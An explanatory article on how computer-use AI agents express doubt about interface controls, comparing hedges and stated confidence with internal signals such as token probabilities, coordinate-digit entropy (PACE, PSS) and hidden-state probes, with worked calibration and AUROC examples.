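# Verbalized uncertainty and internal confidence in computer-use agents

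## How a computer-use agent can show doubt about a control

A computer-use agent, or GUI agent, is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives screenshots and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. Most such agents are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Controls are the buttons, icons, menu items and sliders that an agent operates, and it sometimes has to use one without knowing what it does.

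An agent that doubts a control may write that it is unsure. It may also assign low probabilities to its own output, whatever it wrote, and it may either click anyway or stop and ask. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether these signs agree and which ones a supervisor can rely on. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, collected 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents and found that almost none of the papers from before 2024 were about agents. Much of the evidence therefore comes from models that answer questions in text, or from tests of a single click.

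### One step of an agent

The agent works in a loop with an ordinary program called a harness. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot, and the model returns an action. The harness carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model returns no more actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes this loop, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes nearly the same one for Claude models.

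Anthropic's page also gives a sample response to a user who wants a picture of a cat saved to the desktop. The model writes one sentence saying it will open the web browser to find a picture, then issues a left click at [512, 742], measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screen, and requests a new screenshot. A reader who saw only the click would not know that the model meant to open a browser.

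Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, write the step as a draw from a probability distribution. Leaving aside the store of past examples that some of their agents consult, it is

aₜ ~ π( · | I, hₜ, oₜ)

where aₜ is the action, I the instruction, hₜ the last few screenshots and actions, and oₜ the current screenshot. The model spreads probability over many possible actions, and the harness receives one.

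In an invented example, a user has a project open in a video editor that hardly appears in the model's training data, and asks the agent to shrink it. The toolbar has an unlabeled icon of a strip of film dropping into a box. The icon might compress the media, if the box is an archive, or delete them, if it is a bin. The agent writes "This is probably the compress icon, so I'll click it" and clicks at [1412, 86]. That sentence is its reasoning trace, the text an agent writes before it acts, and "probably" is a hedge.

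### Where a control is and what it does

Grounding, which means turning an instruction such as "click Export" into a position on the screen, is easy here because there is only one icon, in plain view and big enough to hit. The agent could put the pointer on its exact centre a hundred times in a row and still not know whether clicking it would lose the footage, because it doesn't understand what the icon does.

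*AutoGUI-v2* (2026), a benchmark of 2,753 questions about screenshots from six operating systems, measures the two abilities separately. In some questions the model must point to a control from a description of its look, in others from a description of its function. Qwen3-VL-32B, a model with downloadable weights, found 80.7% of the controls from their look and 71.1% from their function. Further questions highlight a control and ask what using it would do, with several answers to choose from. There the order of the models changed: Qwen3-VL-32B got 61.3% right and GPT-5 got 66.5%, although GPT-5 had managed to point to only 3.8% of controls from their function. (A multiple-choice question rewards lucky guesses and pointing hardly does, so the change of order is more telling than the size of the gaps.)

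Not every model does worse from function than from look, although the paper describes the drop as universal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7% from function and 55.5% from look. All these models date from 2025, so the percentages are surely out of date, but they show that a model can be good at one of the two skills and poor at the other.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on search bars and close buttons but worse on the tiny specialised icons of productivity software. Most models also located controls better in crowded surroundings. Qwen3-VL-32B located 64.9% of controls with few neighbours and 79.2% of those with many, presumably because the neighbours indicate what the control does. In the editor, an icon between Render and Export is therefore more likely to be the compression control than one standing alone.

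*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concludes, however, that models mostly know what individual controls do. It drew a red box round each control, so that the model didn't have to locate it, and asked only about its function. Scores ranged from 48% for GLM-4.5 to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper found larger gaps in knowledge of the system's current state and of how interactions work. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 59%, below the 68% of the general model it was built from, even though its developers trained it specifically to operate interfaces. Shi and colleagues suspect that the extra training made it worse at following question prompts, so it may not have lost the knowledge itself.

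They also turned 39 of their questions into small tasks and tested five models on them. Models never completed a task when they had answered the matching question wrongly, and they still failed at least 80% of the time when they had answered it correctly, often because their clicks were imprecise. In this small sample, models needed to know what a control does to complete the task, but that knowledge was usually not enough.

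The icon in the editor is thus a somewhat special case, but specialised software has many like it. *InfraMind* (2025), which proposes agents for running industrial management systems, describes screens full of custom-made controls. Detection software can find these controls, but accurately describing what they do remains the bottleneck.

Choi and colleagues offer a way to sort the resulting mistakes. Their taxonomy has four classes:

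- cognitive failure: the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has finished;
- visual state misunderstanding: it misreads what is on the screen;
- hidden operation blindness: the right operation lies behind a menu or shortcut that it does not find;
- grounding error: it intends the right target and the click misses.

The grounding error label applies only when the agent's reasoning names the right target. If the agent accurately clicks the film icon because it believes the icon compresses the footage, and the footage disappears, the mistake is not a grounding error. The taxonomy has no class for not knowing what a control does, and the closest is cognitive failure. With the small model GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, an AI judge found cognitive failures in 82.6% of tasks and grounding errors in 27.5% (a task could get several labels). Grounding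 errors reached 70.0% on WebForge, whose web pages have many small targets. Cognitive failure also covers many other problems, from wrong formulas to stopping early, so these figures don't show how often a misunderstood control was the cause.

In one illustration, an agent must add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. It opens the Slide menu and clicks the wrong target, which its code comment hedges by calling "likely Slide". Another agent, given full screenshots from earlier runs, picks the correct sidebar icon but misses it by some pixels. More accurate clicking would have fixed only the second agent's error.

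### Words, internal confidence and behaviour

Stated confidence, known in the literature as verbalized confidence, is how sure the agent says it is, either in a hedge or as a number such as "70% sure". A developer usually has to prompt for the number. Internal confidence is how sure the model appears from its output probabilities, from the agreement between repeated samples of the same step, or from its hidden states. Output probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (fragments of text) in its answer. Hidden states are the numbers passed between the network's layers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a click is likely to be wrong. A model's "doubt" may be no more than a low reading on one of these measures.

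When an agent outputs a click, the probabilities of the coordinate tokens are poor evidence of whether it knows what the icon does. The digits of [1412, 86] may all have probabilities close to 1 because the icon's location is clear, even if the agent is unsure whether the icon compresses or deletes. To measure that doubt, one would have to look at other tokens, for instance by comparing the probabilities of "compress" and "delete" in the reasoning trace, or ask the model a separate question.

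The usual way of scoring clicks also fails to separate bad aim from a wrong idea about the control. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses the sensible rule that a click is correct if it lands inside the target's box, but a miss could have either cause. Kumar and colleagues could compare 27 ways of measuring doubt on four agents with downloadable weights, but only eight on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because output probabilities, hidden states and attention maps were unavailable for those models.

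An agent can also show doubt through its actions. Instead of clicking at once, it can hover over the icon to see whether a tooltip appears, zoom in, look for the same command in a menu, ask the user, or abstain (decline to act). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) counts both hedging and refusals as behavioural signals. For agents, it is better to treat words and actions separately, because an agent can express doubt about a click and make that click in the same step.

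The choice between these moves depends on the source of the doubt. Lin and colleagues distinguish missing knowledge, which calls for looking something up, from ambiguity in the request, which calls for asking the user. A tooltip could explain what the film icon does, but the agent would need to ask the user whether "shrink" referred to the size of the file or the length of the video.

### Calibration, expected calibration error and AUROC

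Confidence is calibrated when it matches the rate of success. If an agent says "70%" before each of ten clicks and seven are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a set of clicks, not of any single click. Lin and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always gives the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but does not help tell good predictions from bad.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. The evaluator sorts the clicks into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the clicks:

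ECE = Σ (clicks in bin ÷ all clicks) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on ten clicks, of which seven are right, and 60% on ten others, of which eight are right. With one bin for each confidence level, both bins are off by 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. If all twenty clicks go in one bin instead, average confidence is 75% and fifteen of the twenty are right, so the ECE is zero. The ECE can therefore change with the bins even when the agent's clicks and stated confidence stay the same, yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins.

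AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a doubt score ranks a random wrong action above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Suppose two wrong clicks have doubt scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and three right clicks have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong click has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

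AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the scores are accurate as probabilities. Nor does a low ECE show that they rank outcomes well, since a forecaster that always gives the overall success rate has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A program that holds back the most doubtful tenth of an agent's clicks depends on good ranking, while a user deciding whether to accept a 30% risk of losing video footage needs the 30% to be accurate.

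### Faithful hedges and calibrated hedges

Both measures compare confidence with outcomes, while faithfulness compares the agent's words with its internal confidence. A hedge is faithful when its strength matches that confidence, whether or not the agent is right.

If people take "probably" to mean about 70%, and the model's internal confidence that the film icon compresses is also 70%, then the hedge is faithful. But suppose the agent uses the same wording, with the same internal confidence, for a hundred such icons in unfamiliar editors and is right about only thirty. Its hedges are still faithful because they match its internal confidence, but they are miscalibrated because that confidence is far too high.

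Conversely, a hedge can be calibrated but unfaithful, matching how often the agent is right but not its internal confidence. Suppose an agent has learned in training to write "probably" before it clicks any unlabelled icon, although its internal confidence is 98% every time. If it is right about 70 out of 100 icons, "probably" is accurate for a reader who takes it to mean 70%. The agent would get full marks on a test that compares only stated confidence with outcomes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the general point that scores for verbalized confidence combine whether the model internally registers its uncertainty with whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately.

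The two agents need different fixes. Teaching the overconfident agent to write "possibly" would bring its words closer to its success rate, but they would no longer match its internal confidence, and anything else that relied on that confidence would still go wrong. The agent that writes "probably" out of habit is fine until the software changes, but it will keep writing "probably" in an editor where its guesses are right only three times in ten.

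Someone watching the agent can rarely tell which case they are in. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that users and downstream programs see the generated text but not the probabilities behind it. The text may also be incomplete. According to Anthropic's documentation, its interface returns only a summary of the reasoning, never the raw chain of thought, and many models return no reasoning by default. In the video editor, a monitoring program would receive a sentence and a left click at [1412, 86], and the coordinates would be the same whether the icon compresses or deletes. Because the model can send several actions at once, Anthropic advises developers whose applications ask a human to confirm consequential actions to run that check before each action.

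OpenAI advises that an agent should ask the user immediately before it deletes local or cloud data. This is good advice when the agent knows it is about to delete something, but an agent that wrongly thinks the film icon means compression has no reason to ask. If it says the icon "probably" means compression, that word may be the only warning of the mistake.

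## How agents state doubt in words and numbers

The agent in the video editor wrote "probably" without anyone asking how sure it was. Most research on stated confidence instead studies cases where a developer asks for the model's confidence and gets back a number or a word from a fixed scale. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, reviewed 53 papers and found that 61% of the methods used numbers, 78% relied on prompting, and only 19% dealt with hedges that are a natural part of the answer.

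### Hedges that nobody asked for

People hedge to express doubt, but Ulmer and colleagues point out that they also do it to be polite, especially to a superior, and to avoid blame if they are wrong. Language models learn from text that such people wrote.

In one study, researchers asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 250 trivia questions to test whether the role a model plays changes how it expresses uncertainty. With no role, most models expressed their confidence in words or in numbers, but not both, or did not express it at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty about the same questions, often in both forms. So an agent whose instructions make it deferential may hedge more about a film icon on the screen than one told to act as an expert editor, even if both know equally little about the icon.

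Even a sincere hedge is vague. The probability people mean by "possible", or take it to mean, ranges from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A researcher has to decide how much certainty a hedge conveys before comparing it with a number.

### Asking for a number

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of asking a model for its confidence. In the one-stage format, the model answers a single prompt with its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. For example, a model shown the toolbar and asked what the icon does might reply "compresses the media, 0.7". In the two-stage format, the model first gives only its guess, and the developer asks for the probability in a second message.

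Either format can also require several guesses with a probability for each, which would make the model consider "deletes the media" alongside "compresses the media". The model can instead choose a phrase from a list running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted these phrases to probabilities using either a survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy when it used each phrase.

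Calibration depended heavily on the format of the request. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5-turbo had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068 when it stated its confidence with its answer and 0.131 when it did so in a second turn. On science questions, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the ECE from 0.234 to 0.065, while having the model reason step by step first brought no consistent improvement. These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly useful as evidence that two requests for the same information can produce different numbers. Kumar and colleagues used both formats on interface clicks.

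With an agent, the developer must also decide when to ask for a confidence number. *Last Step Matters* (2026) collected it with the tool call (the structured command through which an agent acts), in tags between the reasoning and the tool call, or through a separate request after each step. In the film icon example, a request after the step would come too late to stop the click unless the harness delayed it.

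The agents in that paper were badly overconfident on long tasks. Halfway through, their average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, their average confidence had dropped to 65%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34.

### P(True)

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure a model's confidence without asking it to state a number. The model first answers a question. The developer then writes a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reads the probability that the model assigns to replying "(A)". This probability is called P(True).

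Suppose the proposed answer is "this icon compresses the media" and the model gives "(A)", which stands for "True", a probability of 0.7. A developer who looked only at the reply would most likely see "True" and would not see the remaining 0.3.

P(True) combines features of stated and internal confidence. As with stated confidence, the developer has to ask the model to judge its answer, so the wording of the question can affect the result. But the score comes from output probabilities, as internal confidence does, so it is unavailable when a company doesn't expose them. Tian and colleagues worked around this by sampling the reply repeatedly and counting how often it was "True", which in effect bases the score on the model's statements again.

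P(True) has an advantage over the probability of the answer itself because it needs only two labels. A model can phrase an open answer in many ways, such as "compresses the media", "reduces the file size" or "archives the clips", so the probability is spread across them.

In tests of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration, and on short questions, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped. Models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. With the film icon, whatever led the model to guess "compresses" may also make that answer look true when the model checks it.

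A researcher can compare "probably" with P(True), which is the model's judgement of a finished claim in a new prompt. That judgement may differ from the probabilities with which the model generated the claim.

### How a model arrives at the number

A model that states its confidence as "0.7" may work out the number when asked, or it may retrieve an evaluation it has already made of its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with downloadable weights.

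The prompt contained a trivia question, the short answer the model had given earlier, a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence classes. The hidden state at any token depends only on the text up to that point, so at the line break the model has processed the answer but not the request. If the hidden state there already influences the stated confidence, the model must have begun evaluating its answer before it processed the request.

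Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the hidden states in several ways:

- They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which pushed stated confidence down to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in one layer only, brought part of the confidence back. Restoring the token after the line break did nothing.
- They replaced the hidden state at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This ablation partly disrupted the confidence reports, and ablating the next token again had no effect.
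- They moved the hidden state at the line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged.

The line break had its greatest influence around layer 25 of the network's 62, while the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its rating, became important only after layer 30. This order is consistent with the last token retrieving information from the line break. With a shorter prompt for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the last token's access to the line break changed the digit in up to 21% of trials. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of trials, no more than a control did.

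The evidence for this direct route is weaker with the longer prompt, where blocking the line break made no difference. The researchers suspect that the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. They regard retrieval as the main mechanism but not necessarily the only one. The line break also played the main role in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning first, the restoring and swapping experiments worked, but ablating the line break had little visible effect, apparently because the reasoning trace also held the information.

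Stated confidence reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Despite this extra information, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

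*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence in stated numbers to a small set of network components that raise the number whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them improved calibration considerably. This finding is compatible with the previous account, because a model may evaluate its answer fairly well and still state too high a number when other components raise it.

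### The same answer under different measurements

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that which signal is better can depend on the text that precedes the answer when researchers measure its probability.

The study tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. For each question, it kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and whether the answer was judged correct fixed. It then computed a token score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so an answer with two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. It computed this score once with the answer placed after the bare question and once with it placed after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

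After the bare question, the token score had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the 0.702 of stated confidence. After the original prompt, it rose to 0.757, above stated confidence. Which signal was better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt, since telling the model to give a short guess, with no mention of confidence, closed most of the gap.

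The average token score also rose, from 0.149 to 0.732. An agent set to stop whenever the score fell below 0.5 would stop at the average score in one context and continue in the other. Kim and Kang recommend that a model deciding whether to give its own answer use the score from the prompt that produced that answer. For a computer-use agent, that prompt includes the instructions, the screenshots and the history of actions. A score computed after the bare question "What does this icon do?" may be quite different.

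When the researchers supplied the answers, models' stated confidence was on average only 0.056 higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs it was the same for both. An agent asked separately about "compresses the media" and "deletes the media" might therefore give the two claims similar confidence. All these tests used short text questions without reasoning, so they don't show how large either effect would be for agents.

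### Tools and long searches

When a model uses tools, the results can change its stated confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use them, and one trained to use them through reinforcement learning. They measured average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong.

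Web search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, its average confidence in them rose from 0.879 without search to 0.901 with prompting and 0.948 after training. A code interpreter made it less confident in its wrong answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the average fell from 0.968 without the interpreter to 0.915 with prompting and 0.868 after training. The trained model was still far too confident, since it solved only 18% of these problems.

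Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns some pages, and the model treats finding something as evidence that its answer is right. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the search and code agents also differed in their tasks and training.

A graphical interface can give both kinds of feedback. An error dialog resembles a failed program, but a click on the wrong icon may lead to another normal-looking screen. If the explanation is right, agents should become overconfident in software that rarely reports errors, but the experiment did not test this.

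In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result with larger models. They asked gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 to answer questions from BrowseComp, which require long web searches, and to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each final answer. Accuracy was close to zero for scores below 70 and more than double the overall average for scores above 95. The scores were still far too high. At most 53% of the answers with scores from 90 to 94 were correct.

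Scores can be far too high and still rank answers well, so the two findings are consistent. Ou and colleagues used only the ranking, making the agent try again, up to ten times, whenever its score fell below a threshold chosen on other questions. In the best version of this method, they also told the agent to avoid its earlier answers. This version raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% on the first attempt to 54.5%, with an average of 3.87 attempts. A majority vote over ten attempts gave 47.5%.

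However, agents' stated confidence does not always rank their successes above their failures. Before any calibration training, the search agents that Xuan and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.67 on two sets of questions, and between 0.70 and 0.87 on a third. Lin and colleagues found that in ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, a baseline that used only the step's position in the run did better than stated confidence on every measure. They also found that a Qwen model and a Llama model both stated confidence above 0.84 in their action at the step where they made their first error.

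That last result is more relevant to the video editor than the scores in BrowseConf, which come after the search has ended. A bad search is easy to repeat, but a supervisor needs the warning about the icon before the agent clicks.

### An unprompted "probably" over an icon

Spontaneous hedges predict errors less well than confidence stated on request, and the evidence for them also comes from text tasks. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. If the editing agent hedged at the same rates, a supervisor who stopped it at every hedge would catch about a quarter of its mistakes and interrupt about one in nine correct actions.

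Answers also rarely acknowledged ambiguity in a request. Of 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, only 27 stated an assumption or noted what was missing. An agent told to "shrink" a project might similarly pick one meaning of the word without mentioning another.

Hedges are also hard to interpret. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which studied models classifying classroom talk, found words such as "might" and "could" more often in incorrect reasoning. The correlation fits both explanations the paper suggests, that models hedge when they are less certain and that hedges are filler in flawed reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that, in mathematics and science problems, sentences opening with "wait" or "but" appeared both before and after the model had settled on its answer, so these words don't reliably show that it is still deciding.

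Models also differ in the words they use to express doubt, so a list of hedging words made for one agent could miss much of another's doubt. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) therefore builds a separate vocabulary for each model and weighs its hedging words against words that indicate checking. On such a measure, "probably the compress icon, let me verify with the tooltip" would count as less doubtful than "probably the compress icon" alone.

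The mechanism that Kumaran and colleagues identified may not apply to these hedges. They checked that the answers in their experiments contained no hedges, and the evaluation they found came after the answer was complete. In "This is probably the compress icon", the model writes "probably" before "compress", so it has no finished claim to evaluate unless it has already named the function earlier in its reasoning. A developer who asked for a number after the sentence but before the click might therefore get a figure that doesn't match the hedge.

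## Reading internal confidence from output probabilities and hidden states

A model can state its confidence in text, as "probably" or "70%". Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also read its output probabilities and hidden states, but users of the big commercial models mostly can't. According to Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities from its reasoning models, Anthropic has never offered them, and Google has switched them off for Gemini 3. The results below therefore come from models with downloadable weights, nearly all of them small.

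### A click as a row of digits

Many agents write a click one token at a time, as they write a sentence. Suppose the agent in the video editor gives positions on a grid that runs from 000 to 999 in each direction. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the film icon at [1412, 86] is at 735 across and 080 down, so the agent writes the click as six digits. For each digit, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write, and in the tests described here it writes the most likely one.

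The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these probabilities, each of which depends on the digits already written:

P = p(d₁) × p(d₂ | d₁) × p(d₃ | d₁, d₂) × …

Entropy also takes account of the digits that the model didn't choose. For the digit in position k it is

Hₖ = −Σ pₖ(v) ln pₖ(v)

where v runs over the possible tokens. Entropy is 0 if one digit has all the probability, 0.69 if two digits have half each, and 2.30 if all ten are equally likely.

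Suppose the model is certain of the first two digits of 735 but gives every last digit the same probability. The click will land somewhere from 730 to 739, a range of about 17 pixels, and the icon probably covers most of it. Now suppose the model is certain of the last two digits but gives 6 and 7 equal chances as the first. The click will land at 735 or at 635. Those positions are 192 pixels apart, far enough to hit a different control. For the horizontal coordinate alone, the two cases give these values:

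| | Doubt over the last digit | Doubt over the first digit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 730 to 739 | 635 or 735 |
| Sequence probability | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average entropy | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Entropy weighted by place | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The harmless doubt looks more serious than the harmful one under both sequence probability and average entropy. Weighting each digit by its place value ranks them correctly.

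### Place-aware coordinate entropy

The weighted measure comes from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, who call it place-aware coordinate entropy, or PACE:

PACE = −Σ vₖHₖ ÷ Σ vₖ

Here vₖ is 100 for a hundreds digit, 10 for a tens digit and 1 for a units digit, and the sums cover both coordinates. With the minus sign, which the table leaves out, a higher score means more confidence. The hundreds digits get about 90% of the weight because a mistake of one in a hundreds digit moves the click by 100 grid units. Li and colleagues present this weighting as a rule of thumb, because entropy isn't a distance.

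The paper gives a real pair of clicks that resembles the invented one. In the statistics program Stata, the agent EvoCUA-8B made a correct click with an entropy of 0.19 in the hundreds digit and 2.29 in the units digit. It made a wrong click with 2.06 in the hundreds digit and 0.27 in the units digit. Plain averaging gave the correct click the higher uncertainty (1.41 against 0.92), and place weighting reversed the order (0.35 against 1.90). P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer, was 0.98 for both clicks.

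The main test was ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 single clicks in professional software such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. PACE had an AUROC of 0.857 for EvoCUA-8B, 0.790 for MAI-UI-8B and 0.900 for UGround-V1-7B. The unweighted entropy of the coordinate digits gave 0.847, 0.759 and 0.876, so most of PACE's performance came from using those digits, and the weighting added a little. Measuring how widely ten sampled clicks scattered gave at most 0.810 and took about ten times as much computation. The weighting helped more on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of easier clicks in consumer apps and websites, where it raised the average AUROC of eight agents by 0.066, compared with 0.019 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

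The lower digits also help predict errors. When EvoCUA-8B's click and the target shared the same hundreds digits, the tens digit predicted errors better than the hundreds digit (0.812 against 0.746). For misses of less than 50 pixels, unweighted entropy did better than PACE for two of the three agents. PACE had its clearest advantage on misses of 150 pixels or more. This trade-off suits a supervisor because a distant miss is more likely to hit another control.

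If EvoCUA-8B held back the half of its scorable ScreenSpot-Pro clicks that PACE rated most doubtful, it would avoid 79% of the wrong ones. Even with a ranking this good, an agent that makes many mistakes has to hold back many of its clicks to avoid most of those mistakes.

PACE gives a ranking, not a probability of success. Raw token probabilities can be badly off as estimates of success. MAI-UI-8B's average token probability over its whole response was 0.952 on ScreenSpot-v2, where 94.5% of its clicks were right. On ScreenSpot-Pro the average was still 0.939, but only 49.4% of its clicks were right. A developer who checked the model only on consumer apps would have thought it well calibrated.

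The method also needs the agent to write each digit of a position as a separate token, on a scale that stays the same from screen to screen. Some models merge several digits into one token. Others write pixel positions whose range changes with the resolution, and for one of these, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the weighting slightly lowered AUROC. In positions such as [1412, 86], the thousands digit can also take up weight while adding little information, because the screen size largely determines it. Li and colleagues found this problem on Android screens 2,100 pixels high, where ignoring the thousands digit raised the gain over plain entropy from 0.020 to 0.061.

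### The Peak Sharpness Score

An earlier measure, the Peak Sharpness Score (PSS), relies on the order of digits. If a model is about to write 6 in a click coordinate, 5 or 7 would put the click nearby, while 1 or 9 would put it much further off. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced PSS in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, where they argued that if a model has a clear idea of the position, its probabilities should form a smooth peak around the chosen digit.

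The score uses logits, the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. For the most important digit of a coordinate, let v₀ to v₉ be the logits of the ten digits, p the digit with the highest logit and m that logit. Tao and colleagues take the average slope from 0 up to the peak and from the peak down to 9, weight each slope by its length, and multiply by the height of the peak:

PSS = 4.5 × m × [p × |slope on the left| + (9 − p) × |slope on the right|] ÷ 9

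(A separate rule covers peaks at 0 and 9.) But an average slope depends only on its two end points. The left slope is (m − v₀) ÷ p and the right slope is (v₉ − m) ÷ (9 − p), so the formula shrinks to

PSS = m × [m − (v₀ + v₉) ÷ 2]

This version uses only the peak and the logits of 0 and 9. For a given peak at 7, the score is the same whether 6 is almost as likely or very unlikely. PSS as defined therefore measures how far the peak stands above the two ends of the scale, rather than the smoothness that motivated it.

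The score still separated some right clicks from wrong ones. On ScreenSpot, a set of clicks on desktop, mobile and web interfaces, ShowUI-2B's average score was 0.59 for correct clicks, 0.54 for near misses and 0.40 for other wrong clicks. UGround-V1-2B's averages were 0.52, 0.43 and 0.25. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model, all three averages were between 0.32 and 0.34. The standard deviations were all around 0.3, so a single click's score is weak evidence of whether that click was correct.

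Tao and colleagues found no significant difference between correct clicks and near misses. They conclude that in a near miss the model recognises the right icon but aims slightly off, while in other wrong clicks it picks the wrong target. ScreenSpot data can't confirm this because they include only the target's position. Tao and colleagues also scattered icons over Windows wallpapers and recorded each icon's position. Perplexity, which rises as token probabilities fall, averaged 1.12 for correct clicks, 1.17 for near misses and 1.30 for clicks close to a wrong icon, which fits their account.

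Cropping the screenshot around the first predicted position made the models more accurate, but it also raised their confidence scores when they were wrong. UGround-V1-2B's average score for its more distant errors rose from 0.25 to 0.46, close to its average of 0.52 for correct clicks on full screenshots. An agent that zooms in before it clicks would therefore need a separate threshold for the zoomed view.

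Li and colleagues found that a baseline they call PSS did worse than PACE. But they computed it as the gap between the two highest logits, so the comparison doesn't test Tao and colleagues' formula.

### Doubt about where and doubt about what

PACE and PSS measure how certain the model is about where to click. They can also reflect doubt about what a control does, if the model is choosing between several controls. For example, if the toolbar also has an icon of a folder with a zip on it, and the agent can't tell which of the two icons compresses the project, the model may divide its probability between their positions, and the split may appear in the hundreds digit. The results for wrong icons suggest this happens at least some of the time.

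When the film icon is the only candidate in view, the entropy of the digits can be near zero even if the model can't identify what the icon does. Entropy can also be near zero with two candidates if the agent has already written in its reasoning trace which one it will click. The tests can't show whether low entropy reflects an understanding of the icon, because the instruction already specifies the target and any click on it counts as a success.

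To measure doubt about the function, a developer could ask the model ten times what the icon does and count the meanings of the answers. If seven answers amount to "compresses the media" and three to "deletes the media", the entropy over the meanings is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, so different wordings of the same meaning count as one answer. As with any measure based on repeated samples, the drawback is the compute needed to generate the extra answers.

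### How a probe works

A probe needs only one answer to produce a score. To build one, researchers run the model on many examples and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this state is a list of about 4,000 numbers. They label each example and train a small classifier to predict the label from these numbers, so the meaning of the score depends mostly on the labels. Running the trained classifier takes a tiny fraction of the time the model needs to write a word.

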